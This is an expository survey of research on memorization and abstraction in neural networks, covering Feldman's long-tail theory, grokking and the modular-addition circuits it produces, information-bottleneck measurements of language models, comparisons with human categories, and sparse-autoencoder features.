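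Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that a learner should often store single examples outright, because they may be all it ever sees of a rare kind. In his basic model, the world contains many types of thing. Each type has a fixed label, and the learner cannot work out the label of a type it has never seen. Feldman shows that

extra error ≥ τ × (number of types seen once that the learner gets wrong)

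Here the extra error is relative to the best possible learner, and τ is the expected frequency of a type that appeared exactly once in the sample. A learner that doesn't store such a type's label makes an error whenever the type comes up again.

The total can be large when the frequencies have a long tail, meaning that many rare types together make up a substantial share of the data. Feldman considers 50,000 examples of 50,000 types that follow Zipf's law, under which the tenth most common type is a tenth as frequent as the most common. About 17 per cent of the examples are the only one of their type. With ten equally common labels, the best possible learner is wrong about 15 per cent of the time, mostly on types it has never seen. A learner that does not store these single examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

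Many stored examples turn out to be useless, but the learner cannot tell in advance which ones. In a case adapted from Feldman, half of all things belong to 500 types that each make up a thousandth of the world. The other half belong to 500,000 types that each make up a millionth. A sample of 1,000 will contain about 684 types that appear only once, of which about 184 are from the more common group. If there are two equally likely labels, storing all 684 lowers the error by about 9.2 percentage points, and nearly all of this comes from the 184 more common types. A learner with room for only half of the 684 would have to choose at random and would lose half the benefit.

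With 10,000 examples, the learner has seen nearly all of the 500 more common types several times. About 4,950 types now appear only once, almost all from the very rare group, and storing them lowers the error by only about 0.25 points. Storing an example therefore helps most when its type is expected to appear about once in the sample.

Feldman's result and Still and Bialek's, which penalizes every additional category, seem to conflict because they concern observations that reveal different amounts. A learner can infer little about a coin from one toss, so it does better to pool the tosses of similar coins. But one reliably labelled photograph of a rare bird is enough to learn the name of its species. When labels are sometimes wrong, Feldman multiplies the loss from ignoring an example by the probability that its label is right minus the probability of the next most likely label. If there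 are two labels and the observed one is right 90 per cent of the time, the loss falls to 80 per cent of its original size. With completely random labels, it falls to zero.

### What image classifiers store

Large neural networks have enough capacity to store examples in this way. Feldman cites experiments by Zhang and colleagues in which a standard network learned 91 per cent of the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, after the researchers had randomized them all. It could not predict the labels of new photographs, because the labels were unrelated to the images. With real labels, such networks typically fit 95 to 100 per cent of their training examples and still classify 50 to 80 per cent of new ones correctly. Being able to store random labels therefore does not stop them from generalizing, but these results do not show that storing examples helps.

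Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured which training examples networks memorize. They count an example as memorized if a network is much more likely to get it right when it is in the training data. They trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70 per cent of the data, and compared those that had seen a given image with those that had not. Removing one example at a time would have taken millions of training runs. They could also see from the comparison which new images each training image helped with.

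In ImageNet, about 32 per cent of the training images had a memorization score of at least 0.3, meaning that training on the image raised the model's chance of labelling it correctly by at least 30 percentage points. Removing these images lowered accuracy on new images by 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for the same number of images chosen at random. Feldman and Zhang found 1,462 test images that depended strongly on particular memorized images, and 1,298 of them depended on just one.

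In CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, removing the memorized training images that strongly helped with particular test images lowered overall accuracy from 76.1 to 73.5 per cent. Accuracy on those test images fell from 72.1 to 45.4 per cent, which accounted for nearly all of the overall drop. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with little variety and many examples of each digit, contained only 35 pairs in which a memorized training image strongly helped with a test image.

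Part of the measured gain comes from flaws in the data and would disappear in a data set without duplicates. The strongest pairs were almost always near duplicates or photographs from the same series, and a network that recognizes a copy has not learned about a rare kind of thing. However, more than 80 per cent of the effects were weaker, and in those pairs the two pictures mostly looked alike without coming from the same series. The long-tail theory explains these weaker pairs well.

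The networks stored exceptions by changing the shape of their general categories, rather than simply keeping a separate list. When Feldman and Zhang kept the internal representation of a fully trained CIFAR-100 network and retrained only its last layer, 38 images had a memorization score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The representation already placed unusual images close to others of the same class.

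Evidence also comes from training networks with differential privacy, which limits memorization by guaranteeing mathematically that no single training example has much effect on the result. In an experiment that Feldman cites, this lowered accuracy from 99.2 to 98 per cent on handwritten digits, and from 92.8 to 82.7 per cent on photographs of house numbers. The private networks mostly fail on unusual examples, as the theory predicts. But private training usually adds random noise, so limited memorization may not explain the whole drop.

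Later work has extended the theory more than settled it. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) applied the tests to language tasks, where earlier researchers had assumed the theory held. The review *SoK* (2023) concludes that networks probably memorize all the examples in the tail, although many of those never help with any test example. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorizing rare examples can also help a network handle new combinations of features. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), memorizing can reduce accuracy when many labels are wrong, and it is unclear how far the theoretical results apply to typical data sets.

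### Examples or categories

A learner with unlimited memory would do best to rely on individual examples when many kinds of thing appear only about once in its data, a single observation is reliable, and it cannot infer the answer for one kind from the others. Names of rare species and irregular verbs meet these conditions fairly well. A bent coin's probability of heads does not, because the learner has to combine many tosses to estimate it, even if it remembers every one.

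A learner that stores examples still needs abstraction, because a stored photograph helps with a new one only if the learner treats the two as the same in some respect. Feldman's extension to realistic data depends on this, because it assumes that learning the answer for one member of a rare group changes the learner's predictions for the others. A learner with unlimited memory would therefore replace some broad categories with small ones, each built around a single example.

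Memory has a further use when data arrive gradually. In Still and Bialek's first test, the smallest sample supported four categories and larger ones supported five. A learner that had kept every observation could sort them again into five categories, but one that had kept only the averages for its four categories could not. With a larger memory, the learner would not have been justified in adding the fifth category any sooner, but it could have used all of its data once it was.

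## A neural network that learns clock arithmetic

A learner can also save memory by structural compression, which means finding a rule that can regenerate the details. Clock arithmetic is a small, well-studied example. On a twelve-hour clock, five hours after 9 is 2, because the count starts again at 12. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12. On a clock with 113 hours, numbered from 0 to 112, 100 + 50 is 37. The addition table for this clock has 113 × 113, or 12,769, entries. Each entry is one of 113 numbers and takes 6.8 bits, so the whole table takes about 87,000 bits. A programmer can write the rule as (a+b)%113, which takes nine characters, or 72 bits, and reproduces the table exactly.

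### Learning the rule late

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) taught tables like this one to small transformers, the type of neural network that language models use. They trained each network on some of the entries and tested it on the others. The numbers were arbitrary symbols to the network, with nothing to show that 38 comes after 37.

In one run, the network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. It got almost all of those entries right within 1,000 training steps, but after 100,000 steps it had barely begun to improve on the other half, which it mastered only after nearly a million steps. Power and colleagues named this delayed generalization grokking.

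### How the network adds

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network had learned. They trained a small transformer on 30 per cent of the table for addition modulo 113, or about 3,830 sums. The network memorized these sums within about 1,400 passes through the data, but got the rest right only after about 10,000.

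The network turns each number into a rotation, like a dial whose hand turns 14/113 of a full circle, or 44.6°, for each step from one number to the next. Not counting whole turns, 100 puts the hand at 140.2° and 50 puts it at 70.1°. The two rotations together bring it to 210.3°, which is also the position of 37. The sum is 150, and subtracting 113 to get 37 leaves the hand where it was, because 113 steps make exactly 14 full turns.

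Instead of the angles themselves, the network uses their cosines and sines, and combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 100 + 50, the first gives (−0.768)(0.341) − (0.640)(0.940), or −0.864, and the second gives −0.504. These are the cosine and sine of 210.3°. The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between its position and the result. The right answer, 37, scores 1, but 45 is only 3.2° away on this dial and scores 0.998, so one dial barely separates them. The network therefore uses five dials, which turn by 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 parts in 113 of a circle at each step, and adds up the scores. The table shows the result for four possible answers if all five dials count equally.

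| Possible answer | Dial 14 | Dial 35 | Dial 41 | Dial 42 | Dial 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 53 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

Among the wrong answers, 53 has the highest score. The answer 38 scores far lower, although it is only one away from the right answer, so the network's method is quite unlike roughly estimating the sum.

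Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network. They replaced the output of 433 of its 512 neurons with the formulas they had inferred, which raised its error by only 3 per cent and changed none of its answers. When they deleted everything in the output except the signals for the five dials, the error fell by 70 per cent. When they deleted only those signals, the network did worse than if it had given all 113 answers equal probability. Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, used the same method with three or four dials each, though the dials differed between networks.

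Later studies found similar methods in much larger systems. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers on a helix, a circle stretched out along a line, and add them by rotation. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, shows in *a geometric calculator* that a language model adds on circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10 at the same time. To compute 6 + 8, for example, it adds the remainders 1 and 3 on the circle of period 5. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that a model that generates its answers as images uses the same trigonometric identities.

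These learners differ in detail but may all have found the same general rule. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that simple networks without the attention mechanism of transformers used every possible frequency, which would be 56 dials for a clock of 113 hours, while one-layer transformers used far fewer. According to *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026), McCracken and colleagues claim that both types carry out the same abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders.

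### Why the network gives up its table

A network that already gets every training example right seems to have no reason to change. The usual explanation is weight decay, a standard technique that slightly shrinks all the network's connection strengths, or weights, at every training step. Training then minimizes roughly

error on the training data + α × ½ × (sum of the squared weights)

where α sets the strength of the decay. The second term plays the same role as the penalty on bits in the example of the sixteen animals.

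To track the change of method, Nanda and colleagues measured throughout training how well the network would do using only its five dials. The dials began to work soon after pass 1,400 and improved steadily until about pass 9,400, while the network's performance on new sums hardly changed. Accuracy on new sums jumped only in the last stage of this gradual process, when weight decay removed the memorized answers.

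Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain why the rotations replace memorization. A network can reduce its training error further by giving its correct answers more confidently, but this takes larger weights. They call a method efficient if it produces confident answers with small weights. Memorizing each additional sum takes larger weights, whereas the rotations handle new sums with the same weights. Memorizing should therefore be more efficient below a critical number of training sums, and the rotations above it.

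To check this, the researchers trained networks on sums with random answers, which the networks could only memorize. The more answers these networks had to memorize, the larger the weights they needed to reach the same confidence. Networks that used rotations needed weights of the same size however many sums they had seen.

The theory also predicts that a network can lose the rule after learning it. Varma and colleagues took networks that had mastered the whole table and continued to train them on a small part of it. If that part was below the critical size, accuracy on the remaining sums fell to almost zero, although nothing in the new training data contradicted the rule. As predicted, the strength of the weight decay did not affect the size at which this happened. They also trained 200 networks from scratch on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums, slightly above their estimate of the critical size.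 At least six of these ended up between the two methods, including one that got 83 per cent of new sums right. The critical size for this type of network is therefore somewhat below 1,500 sums, or less than 12 per cent of the table.

Weight decay cannot be the whole explanation, because the million-step run by Power and colleagues did not use it. Varma and colleagues suggest that ordinary training by itself also favours efficient methods, though more weakly. Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic, and even outside neural networks. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced it with images, language and molecules, and Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression. Miller and colleagues think it may occur in any model whose search for a solution is guided by both error and complexity.

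### Larger networks

If networks find the rule because they lack the memory to store the table, larger networks should memorize the table instead. Song and Ye (2026), *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained transformers of many sizes on half of the division table for clocks of different sizes. They first measured how much random data a network could store, which was about 0.785 bits per weight. Half of the division table modulo 113 contains about 43,000 bits, so a network should need about 55,000 weights to memorize it.

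The smallest networks that mastered the task were slightly smaller than this, so they learned the rule without having room for the table. Somewhat larger networks had enough room for the table but still learned the rule straight away. Only even larger networks memorized the answers first and grokked later.

Song and Ye explain this as a race between memorizing the answers and learning the rule. Larger networks do both faster, but memorizing speeds up more. According to one of their fitted formulas, a network with twice the capacity needed to store the answers memorizes them in about 3,100 passes, and one with four times the capacity needed does so in about 190. Grokking begins near the network size at which memorizing becomes faster than learning the rule, though it typically began at a size about a third smaller than predicted. The main comparison covers only ten clock sizes, and the formulas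 must be recalibrated for each training method. The larger networks still found the rule, because weight decay continued to penalize the table of answers after they had memorized it.

### Coarse-graining and structural compression

There are two ways to shorten the addition table. Coarse-graining merges states into groups and discards the differences within each group. For example, a learner could record only whether each sum is small (0 to 56) or large (57 to 112). This takes one bit per entry instead of 6.8, but someone who knows only that 100 + 50 is small has one chance in 57 of guessing the answer. Structural compression, such as replacing the table with the rule for the clock, loses no information, and the rule is far shorter than even the list of small and large sums.

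One learner can discard information about its inputs and still compress the answers exactly. The table contains 113 sums whose answer is 37, including 100 + 50 and 20 + 17, and the network's rotations bring all of them to the same position. The network therefore keeps the answer and discards which sum produced it, as the information bottleneck would if only the answer mattered.

The standard measure of structural compression is Kolmogorov complexity, which *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) defines as the length of the shortest program that generates an object. Storing the first million digits of pi individually takes 3.3 million bits, but a program of a few hundred characters can calculate them all. A million rolls of a ten-sided die would look just as irregular, but almost certainly no program that short could generate them.

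The length of the shortest program doesn't separate an object's regularities from its accidents. Kolmogorov proposed a way to do this in a talk in Tallinn in 1974, as *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) recounts. One describes the object in two stages, first a set that contains it and then its position within that set. The structure function records how many bits the position takes when the description of the set may use at most α bits:

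h(α) = log₂ of the size of the smallest set that contains the object and has a description of at most α bits

Suppose a string of 1,000 binary digits contains 100 ones in random places. The set of all strings of that length has a very short description, but identifying this string within the set takes another 1,000 bits. Adding that the string has exactly 100 ones lengthens the description by about 10 bits and reduces the remainder to 464. After that, each extra bit of description removes only about one bit of remainder, because only the random positions of the ones are left to describe. *An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence* (2022) calls the length of the description at this point the object's sophistication, the amount of information needed to grasp all its regularities. For pi or the clock table, the rule describes a set with a single member, so there is no remainder.

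Neither measure captures how long the program takes to run. The physicist Charles Bennett therefore introduced logical depth, which he first defined as the running time of the shortest program. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) traces the idea from that definition to a more robust one, which considers how much shorter a program can be if it has more time to run. A million zeros are shallow because a short program prints them quickly. A million die rolls are also shallow because the program copies them out. The digits of pi are deeper because they have a short description but take more computation to produce. Nobody could calculate a million digits by hand, but a laptop can do it in seconds.

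The pressure for small weights is connected to compression. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that for certain transformers the smallest weights that can compute a function grow in proportion to K/log₂ K, where K is the function's Kolmogorov complexity. The proof shows that a network with few nonzero weights has a short description, because it is enough to list where those weights are, and that a suitable arrangement of nonzero weights can store any program. The theorem applies to networks that run the same layer repeatedly and store their weights with fixed precision, which the network of Nanda and colleagues does not do. It also does not show that training finds the smallest weights.

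### What more computation does to each

Greater capacity weakens the case for coarse-graining here, as it did with the sixteen animals, because a learner with 87,000 spare bits can store every answer.

For structural compression, more computation helps the learner find rules and then use them. Finding them can take a lot of computation. Power and colleagues trained networks on part of a table showing how pairs of rearrangements of five objects combine. When the networks saw between 25 and 30 per cent of the table, each percentage point less data raised the typical time to generalize by 40 to 50 per cent. At that rate, a network needs five to eight times as much training to learn the rule from 25 per cent of the table as from 30 per cent. Computation can thus partly replace data, although according to Varma and colleagues it cannot do so below the critical dataset size.

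The networks failed to learn some rules, even short ones. They did not learn x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 in the time allowed, even from 95 per cent of the table, so the data was effectively random to them. A learner with more computation could try longer or search differently, so it might find an exact rule where a weaker one has to memorize or guess.

Using a rule takes computation, so whether a rule is worth having depends on how much computation it needs. A learner with a huge memory and a slow processor would do better to store the digits of pi it needs, while one with a fast processor could keep a program that computes them. More computing power therefore makes deeper rules practical, though for some processes no method is much faster than running them step by step.

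Extra memory alone can instead reduce the benefit of learning a rule. The networks of Nanda and colleagues did not grok without weight decay or some other penalty on complexity, and a learner that already has the whole table and can store it without penalty gains little from a rule. But a learner that has seen only some of the sums still needs the rule for the others.

### Data with noise

Unlike nearly all measurements of the real world, the clock table contains no errors. One objection to structural compression as a model of science is that a rule reproducing every detail of those measurements would have to reproduce their errors too.

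Suppose 5 per cent of the table's entries (638) are wrong at random. An exact description now needs the rule and a list of exceptions. Each exception takes about 13.6 bits for its place in the table and 6.8 for the wrong answer, so the list takes about 13,000 bits, compared with 72 for the rule. The list is useless for predicting anything else. A sensible learner keeps the rule and replaces the list with an error rate of about one in twenty. Replacing the list is coarse-graining, since it treats all the errors as the same. A good theory of noisy data therefore needs both kinds of abstraction.

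The principle of minimum description length formalizes this by choosing the model that minimizes

length of the model + length of the data when the model is known

*The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) applies the idea to the networks themselves, whose weights also contain noise. According to the paper, a simplified model with that noise removed can compress the data exactly into less space than the original can, because describing the simpler model can save more space than the extra corrections take up.

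Noise in the training data can also hide a rule that a network has partly learned. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026), networks trained on modular addition with many wrong labels failed to generalize, but their weights still largely had the right pattern of angles. Idealized networks built from the angles in those weights reached 95.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 0.4 per cent for the originals. The paper concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already present.

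What counts as noise also depends on the learner. Someone who doesn't know a program that generates the digits of pi would take them for rolls of a ten-sided die, and would be right to summarize them by saying that each digit appears about a tenth of the time. A learner with more computing power might discover such a program and use it to reproduce every digit. It could not compress real die rolls this way, but if it found no short program, it could not be sure that none existed. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data, is not computable, so a search can keep finding shorter programs without knowing, in general, whether it has reached the shortest.

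## Language models from one billion parameters upward

Researchers could check whether a network had found the rule behind the clock table because they already knew the rule. Language models learn to predict ordinary text, and nobody knows a short rule that generates it. A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens, and each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Larger models predict text better. They might do so by keeping finer distinctions in their activations, or fewer but more useful ones.

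A model's number of parameters does not determine its rate. The parameters are the weights that turn text into activations, while the rate is the number of bits the activations carry about the text. On the clock with 113 hours, a pair of numbers takes 13.6 bits and their sum takes 6.8. A network with too few weights to do the addition must pass on both numbers to preserve the answer. A network with enough weights can add them and keep only the sum, so the larger network can have the lower rate.

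### A theory of training in two phases

In *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015) treated each layer of a network as a summary of the input. Each layer computes its activations only from the layer before it, so later layers cannot recover information about the right answer that an earlier layer loses. The ideal network would discard irrelevant detail layer by layer and keep everything relevant to the answer.

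They also argued that a network must compress to do well on new examples. They relied on Shamir, Sabato and Tishby's bound on sampling error, which grows in proportion to the number of categories. A representation that carries R bits has roughly 2^R categories, so each extra bit doubles the bound. But the bound describes only the worst case, and a network that doesn't compress may still generalize.

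The first experiment seemed to confirm the theory. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, tracked a small network with 4,096 possible inputs through training. At first, the layers gained information about both the input and the answer. After about 350 passes through the data, they began to lose information about the input, and this phase lasted much longer. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this compression to the randomness of training, which adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples. Early on, different batches move the weights in similar directions. Later the adjustments are mostly noise, which in their view removes irrelevant detail.

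Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, traced the second phase to how the experiment measured information. Each unit multiplied its input by a weight and applied tanh, an S-shaped function that flattens at −1 and 1. To count bits, the experimenters had divided the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins. If a unit's outputs spread evenly over the bins, knowing the bin gives 4.9 bits about the input. As the weight grows, nearly all the outputs fall into the first and last bins, and the figure drops to about 1 bit. Weights normally grow during training, so a tanh network appears to compress.

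Saxe and colleagues replaced tanh with ReLU, a more widely used function that sets negative values to 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. The layers' information about the input then rose throughout training. Tanh networks compressed about as much when every training step used all the data, so randomness in training was not the cause. Some networks generalized without compressing, and others compressed without generalizing. Part of the original idea held up, because when only some of the inputs mattered for the task, the layers did lose information about the others, even while their total information rose. They lost it while the network was learning the task, not in a later phase.

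Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues found in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that a tanh network without internal noise almost always gives two different inputs different activations, even if the difference is minute. Its activations therefore identify the input at every stage of training, and with 4,096 equally likely inputs they always carry 12 bits of information about it. The changes in information that earlier researchers had measured came from grouping the activations into bins.

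To get a meaningful number, Goldfeld and colleagues added random noise to each unit. Networks that classified handwritten digits made 50 errors without noise, 51 at a noise level of 0.1, and 2,200 at a level of 0.5. In the noisy networks, information about the input fell when training moved the activations of one class so close together that the noise made them hard to tell apart. The bins had been measuring the same clustering in networks without noise. A noise-free network of this kind thus loses no information about the input, and the number of bits it seems to keep depends on how precisely someone measures its activations.

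The argument over compression continued for several years. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) defended compression on the ground that the result depends on the estimation method. *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reported no compression in standard image networks, even with tanh. According to *Understanding and Leveraging the Learning Phases of Neural Networks* (2023), a 2021 review by Geiger concluded that compression was more likely absent, and Lorenzen and colleagues observed it consistently only in the output layer.

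### Measuring a language model

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Is Forgetting*, applied the theory to language models. Binning every unit would take too much memory, since the largest model whose training they followed has 5,120 units in each of 64 layers. They used a cheaper estimate instead:

1. Scale every token's activations in a layer to the same length, so that only their direction counts.
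2. Pick 100 random reference directions and divide each token among them, giving larger shares to the directions closest to it.
3. Average the shares over many tokens and calculate the entropy of the result. Divide by the highest possible entropy, so that 1 means the tokens point evenly in all directions, and average over the layers.
4. Do the same for the tokens that share a label, such as all occurrences of "dog", and subtract the average over all labels.

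The difference is the complexity, I(X;Z). Complexity is high if all occurrences of "dog" point one way and other words point elsewhere. If the occurrences of "dog" point in as many directions as all tokens together, knowing the word gives no information about the activations, so it adds nothing to the complexity. Accuracy is calculated the same way, using the text that follows each token instead of the token itself. Conklin and colleagues call accuracy divided by complexity the optimality of a model. It equals 1 when the model has one bit of information about the coming text for every bit it keeps about the text so far.

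They calculated these figures for the OLMo2 models, whose developers published versions from throughout training, using 10,000 passages from C4, a large collection of web text. In the 7-billion-parameter model, complexity and accuracy first rose together. When the model's prediction error began to level off, complexity fell while accuracy held steady, much as the theory had predicted for simple networks. The 32-billion-parameter model changed similarly.

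The model with 1 billion parameters went through the first phase and then failed to compress. It oscillated for much of its training and drifted slowly away from the ideal ratio. Compared with the larger models, it also kept more information about the individual token and less about the words before it. Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model needs a minimum number of parameters to compress data of a given complexity, which fits the clock example.

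Models from two other families show that size is only part of the explanation.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Tokens per parameter | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 1B | 1 | 4 | 4,000 | Expanded, then drifted from the ideal |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 1.7 | 11 | 6,500 | Expanded and compressed, but stayed short of the ideal |
| Pythia 1.4B | 1.4 | 0.3 | 210 | Expanded, then compressed |
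| Pythia 6.9B | 6.9 | 0.3 | 43 | Still expanding late in training |

The smaller Pythia model compressed, though it is only slightly larger than the OLMo2 model that did not compress and was trained on less than a tenth as much text. The larger Pythia model had apparently not been trained on enough text to finish expanding. Whether a model compresses may therefore depend on the amount of training text per parameter, but four models trained on different data can only suggest this.

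Conklin and colleagues also related the complexity, accuracy and optimality of 47 finished models from six families to the models' average scores on six benchmarks, which covered mathematics, science questions, reasoning and following instructions. Models with lower complexity tended to score higher (rank correlation −0.38). Optimality also predicted the scores (0.52), but accuracy alone did not (0.08). At the level of single tokens, the better models thus tended to keep less information about their input but about as much about what came next. A larger share of their activations also represented a token's context.

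The strongest predictor, at 0.76, was how well a model's activations separated answers that human raters preferred from answers they rejected. Raters often prefer correct answers, which may explain much of this result. Optimality did not predict how well models follow instructions. The 47 models are not all independent cases, because models in the same family share data and training methods.

### What the measurements leave out

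Conklin and colleagues could compute the true limit only for vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens, so these comparisons use a simplified ideal, the straight line on which accuracy equals complexity. The best possible code may lie well below that line. Suppose the current word carries one bit that matters, and that this bit predicts one bit of the next word correctly nine times in ten. A code that keeps it has all the information available about the next word, yet it gains only 0.53 bits of accuracy for 1 bit of complexity. Its optimality is 0.53, even though more training could not raise its accuracy.

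The measurements also cover only short contexts, since the labels describe at most four tokens and the models read up to 512 at a time. Longer labels are often rare, and a label that occurs once in the sample is measured from a single token, whether it describes the preceding or the following text. If every label occurred only once, complexity and accuracy would be equal, and any model, even an untrained one, would have an optimality of 1. Conklin and colleagues consider the estimates reliable for labels of up to three tokens and noisy for four. Still, some of the closeness to the line at longer contexts may come from the sample and not from the models.

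The method also needs access to a model's activations, so it covers only models with published weights. This excludes the most capable commercial systems.

The main limitation in studying finer categories is the use of only 100 reference directions, which can register at most 6.6 bits per layer, however large the model is. A model that kept thousands of fine distinctions between tokens pointing in nearly the same direction would look no more complex than one that merged them. The results show that larger models make better use of broad differences in direction, but not what happens to small ones.

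### Bird, furniture and the shape of a category

One way to look for finer structure is to compare a model's groups with human ones. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, took 1,049 items in 34 categories from psychology experiments of the 1970s, in which people had rated how good an example of its category each item was. A robin, for instance, is a more typical bird than a penguin. Shani, Soffer and colleagues extracted the activations for each item from more than 40 models, most of which had between 300 million and 72 billion parameters.

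Shani and colleagues obtained groups from each model with k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each item to the nearest of a chosen number of centres, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats. They used as many groups as there were human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the match with the human categories averaged about 0.55 in the best layer of each model. An older model, BERT-large, reached 0.60 with only 340 million parameters. The input-layer scores are harder to interpret, because the reported average is about 0.45 but the detailed results list no score above 0.29, and most are below 0.1.

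Model size made no clear difference in English, but larger models agreed better with the human categories when Shani and colleagues translated the items into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian. The researchers think smaller models had seen too little text in those languages, which would mean that they were limited by training data.

Agreement with people was weak within the categories. The researchers measured how closely the activations for words such as "robin" and "penguin" pointed in the same direction as those for "bird" and compared the results with people's ratings. In the input layer, the correlations for Llama models with 70 billion parameters were between 0.12 and 0.16. Word2Vec, a 2013 method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, reached 0.35 to 0.44. The low Llama correlations may reflect the input layer more than what the large models know, because Llama's vocabulary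 splits an item into 2.2 pieces on average and the input layer has not yet combined them. However, the correlations were no better in the layers that best matched the human categories.

Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress more aggressively than people, who keep richer and less efficient concepts. They scored each grouping by adding its complexity to the average squared distance between an item's activations and the centre of its group. The models' groups scored better than the human categories, whatever the number of groups.

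Their clustering method makes this result almost inevitable. K-means searches for the groups with the smallest squared distances, and the score rewards small squared distances. Suppose a model places four items at 0, 1, 10 and 11 on a line. K-means pairs 0 with 1 and 10 with 11, so each item is half a unit from its centre and the average squared distance is 0.25. If people pair 0 with 10 and 1 with 11 because of something the line does not capture, the average is 25. Both groupings carry 1 bit, and adding that to the averages gives scores of 1.25 and 26. If the researchers had taken the distances from people's own judgments of similarity, the human categories would probably have scored better.

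The comparison therefore shows only that the two groupings differ, which the agreement scores had already shown, not that models compress more. Each item keeps its own activations, so the models did not sort the items into groups, and the researchers chose the number of groups. A fairer test would measure distances that neither grouping was fitted to.

Shani and colleagues also found no relation between this score and the results of 13 models on a test of general knowledge. With 13 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.55 to be statistically significant, so they could easily have missed one as large as the 0.52 that Conklin and colleagues found for their own measure.

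Image models seem to have the opposite weakness. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler et al., 2024) reports that these models capture fine similarities between pictures but miss the broad divisions that people make, such as that between living things and objects. The sixteen animals suggest one reason. A classifier that learns from labels alone usually receives the same penalty for calling a beagle a collie as for calling it a snake. If every mistake has a loss of 1, the average loss is 0.94 for guessing at random, 0.75 for knowing the kind and 0 for knowing the animal. The first two bits now reduce the loss by only 0.19 and the next two reduce it by 0.75, so whenever the first two are worth storing, the next two are as well, and naming only the kind is never the best choice at any penalty per bit. Extra capacity would not lead such a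 learner to the category "dog", because its task does not reward learning that category.

### Features that split

Another tool, the sparse autoencoder, can detect far more than 100 directions. It is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Its training penalizes reconstruction errors and the use of many features at once. People can often name a feature by looking at the text that activates it.

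Bricken and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries of different sizes on the same small language model and found that features split as the dictionary grew. A small dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. A larger one had three. One responded mostly to the letters, another to the digits, and the third to stretches that encoded ordinary text.

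This looks like the refinement that rate-distortion theory predicts when more bits are available, although only the dictionary grew and the language model stayed the same. Researchers disagree about whether the finer features belong to the model or to the dictionary.

The example of the sixteen animals shows how the tool could produce them. Suppose a model represents a beagle as the sum of a direction for "dog" and a direction for its breed. A dictionary with 4 features for kinds and 16 for breeds reproduces this exactly, but two features must be active for each animal. A dictionary with one feature for each whole animal needs only one active feature, so the penalty on active features favours it. That dictionary has no feature for "dog", although the model still has a direction for it.

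Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found sparse autoencoder features that seemed to stand for words beginning with a particular letter but did not activate on some of those words, because more specific features activated instead. Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that larger dictionaries of features contained some that smaller ones had missed and others that only refined existing ones. The researchers could also break single features down further, so no size of dictionary gave the model's basic units.

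A fine-grained feature that improves the reconstruction reflects a real difference in the activations, but this is weak evidence that the feature represents a category, because a noise-free network can preserve almost any difference between its inputs. Better evidence comes from changing the feature inside the model and checking whether the model's predictions change as the feature's name suggests.

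### More features than dimensions

A dictionary can have many more features than a layer has units because models appear to store features in overlapping directions, which is called superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. The networks kept only the two most important features when all five were usually present, but when each was usually absent they kept all five, with directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Overlapping directions interfere with one another, but this rarely matters if the features seldom occur together.

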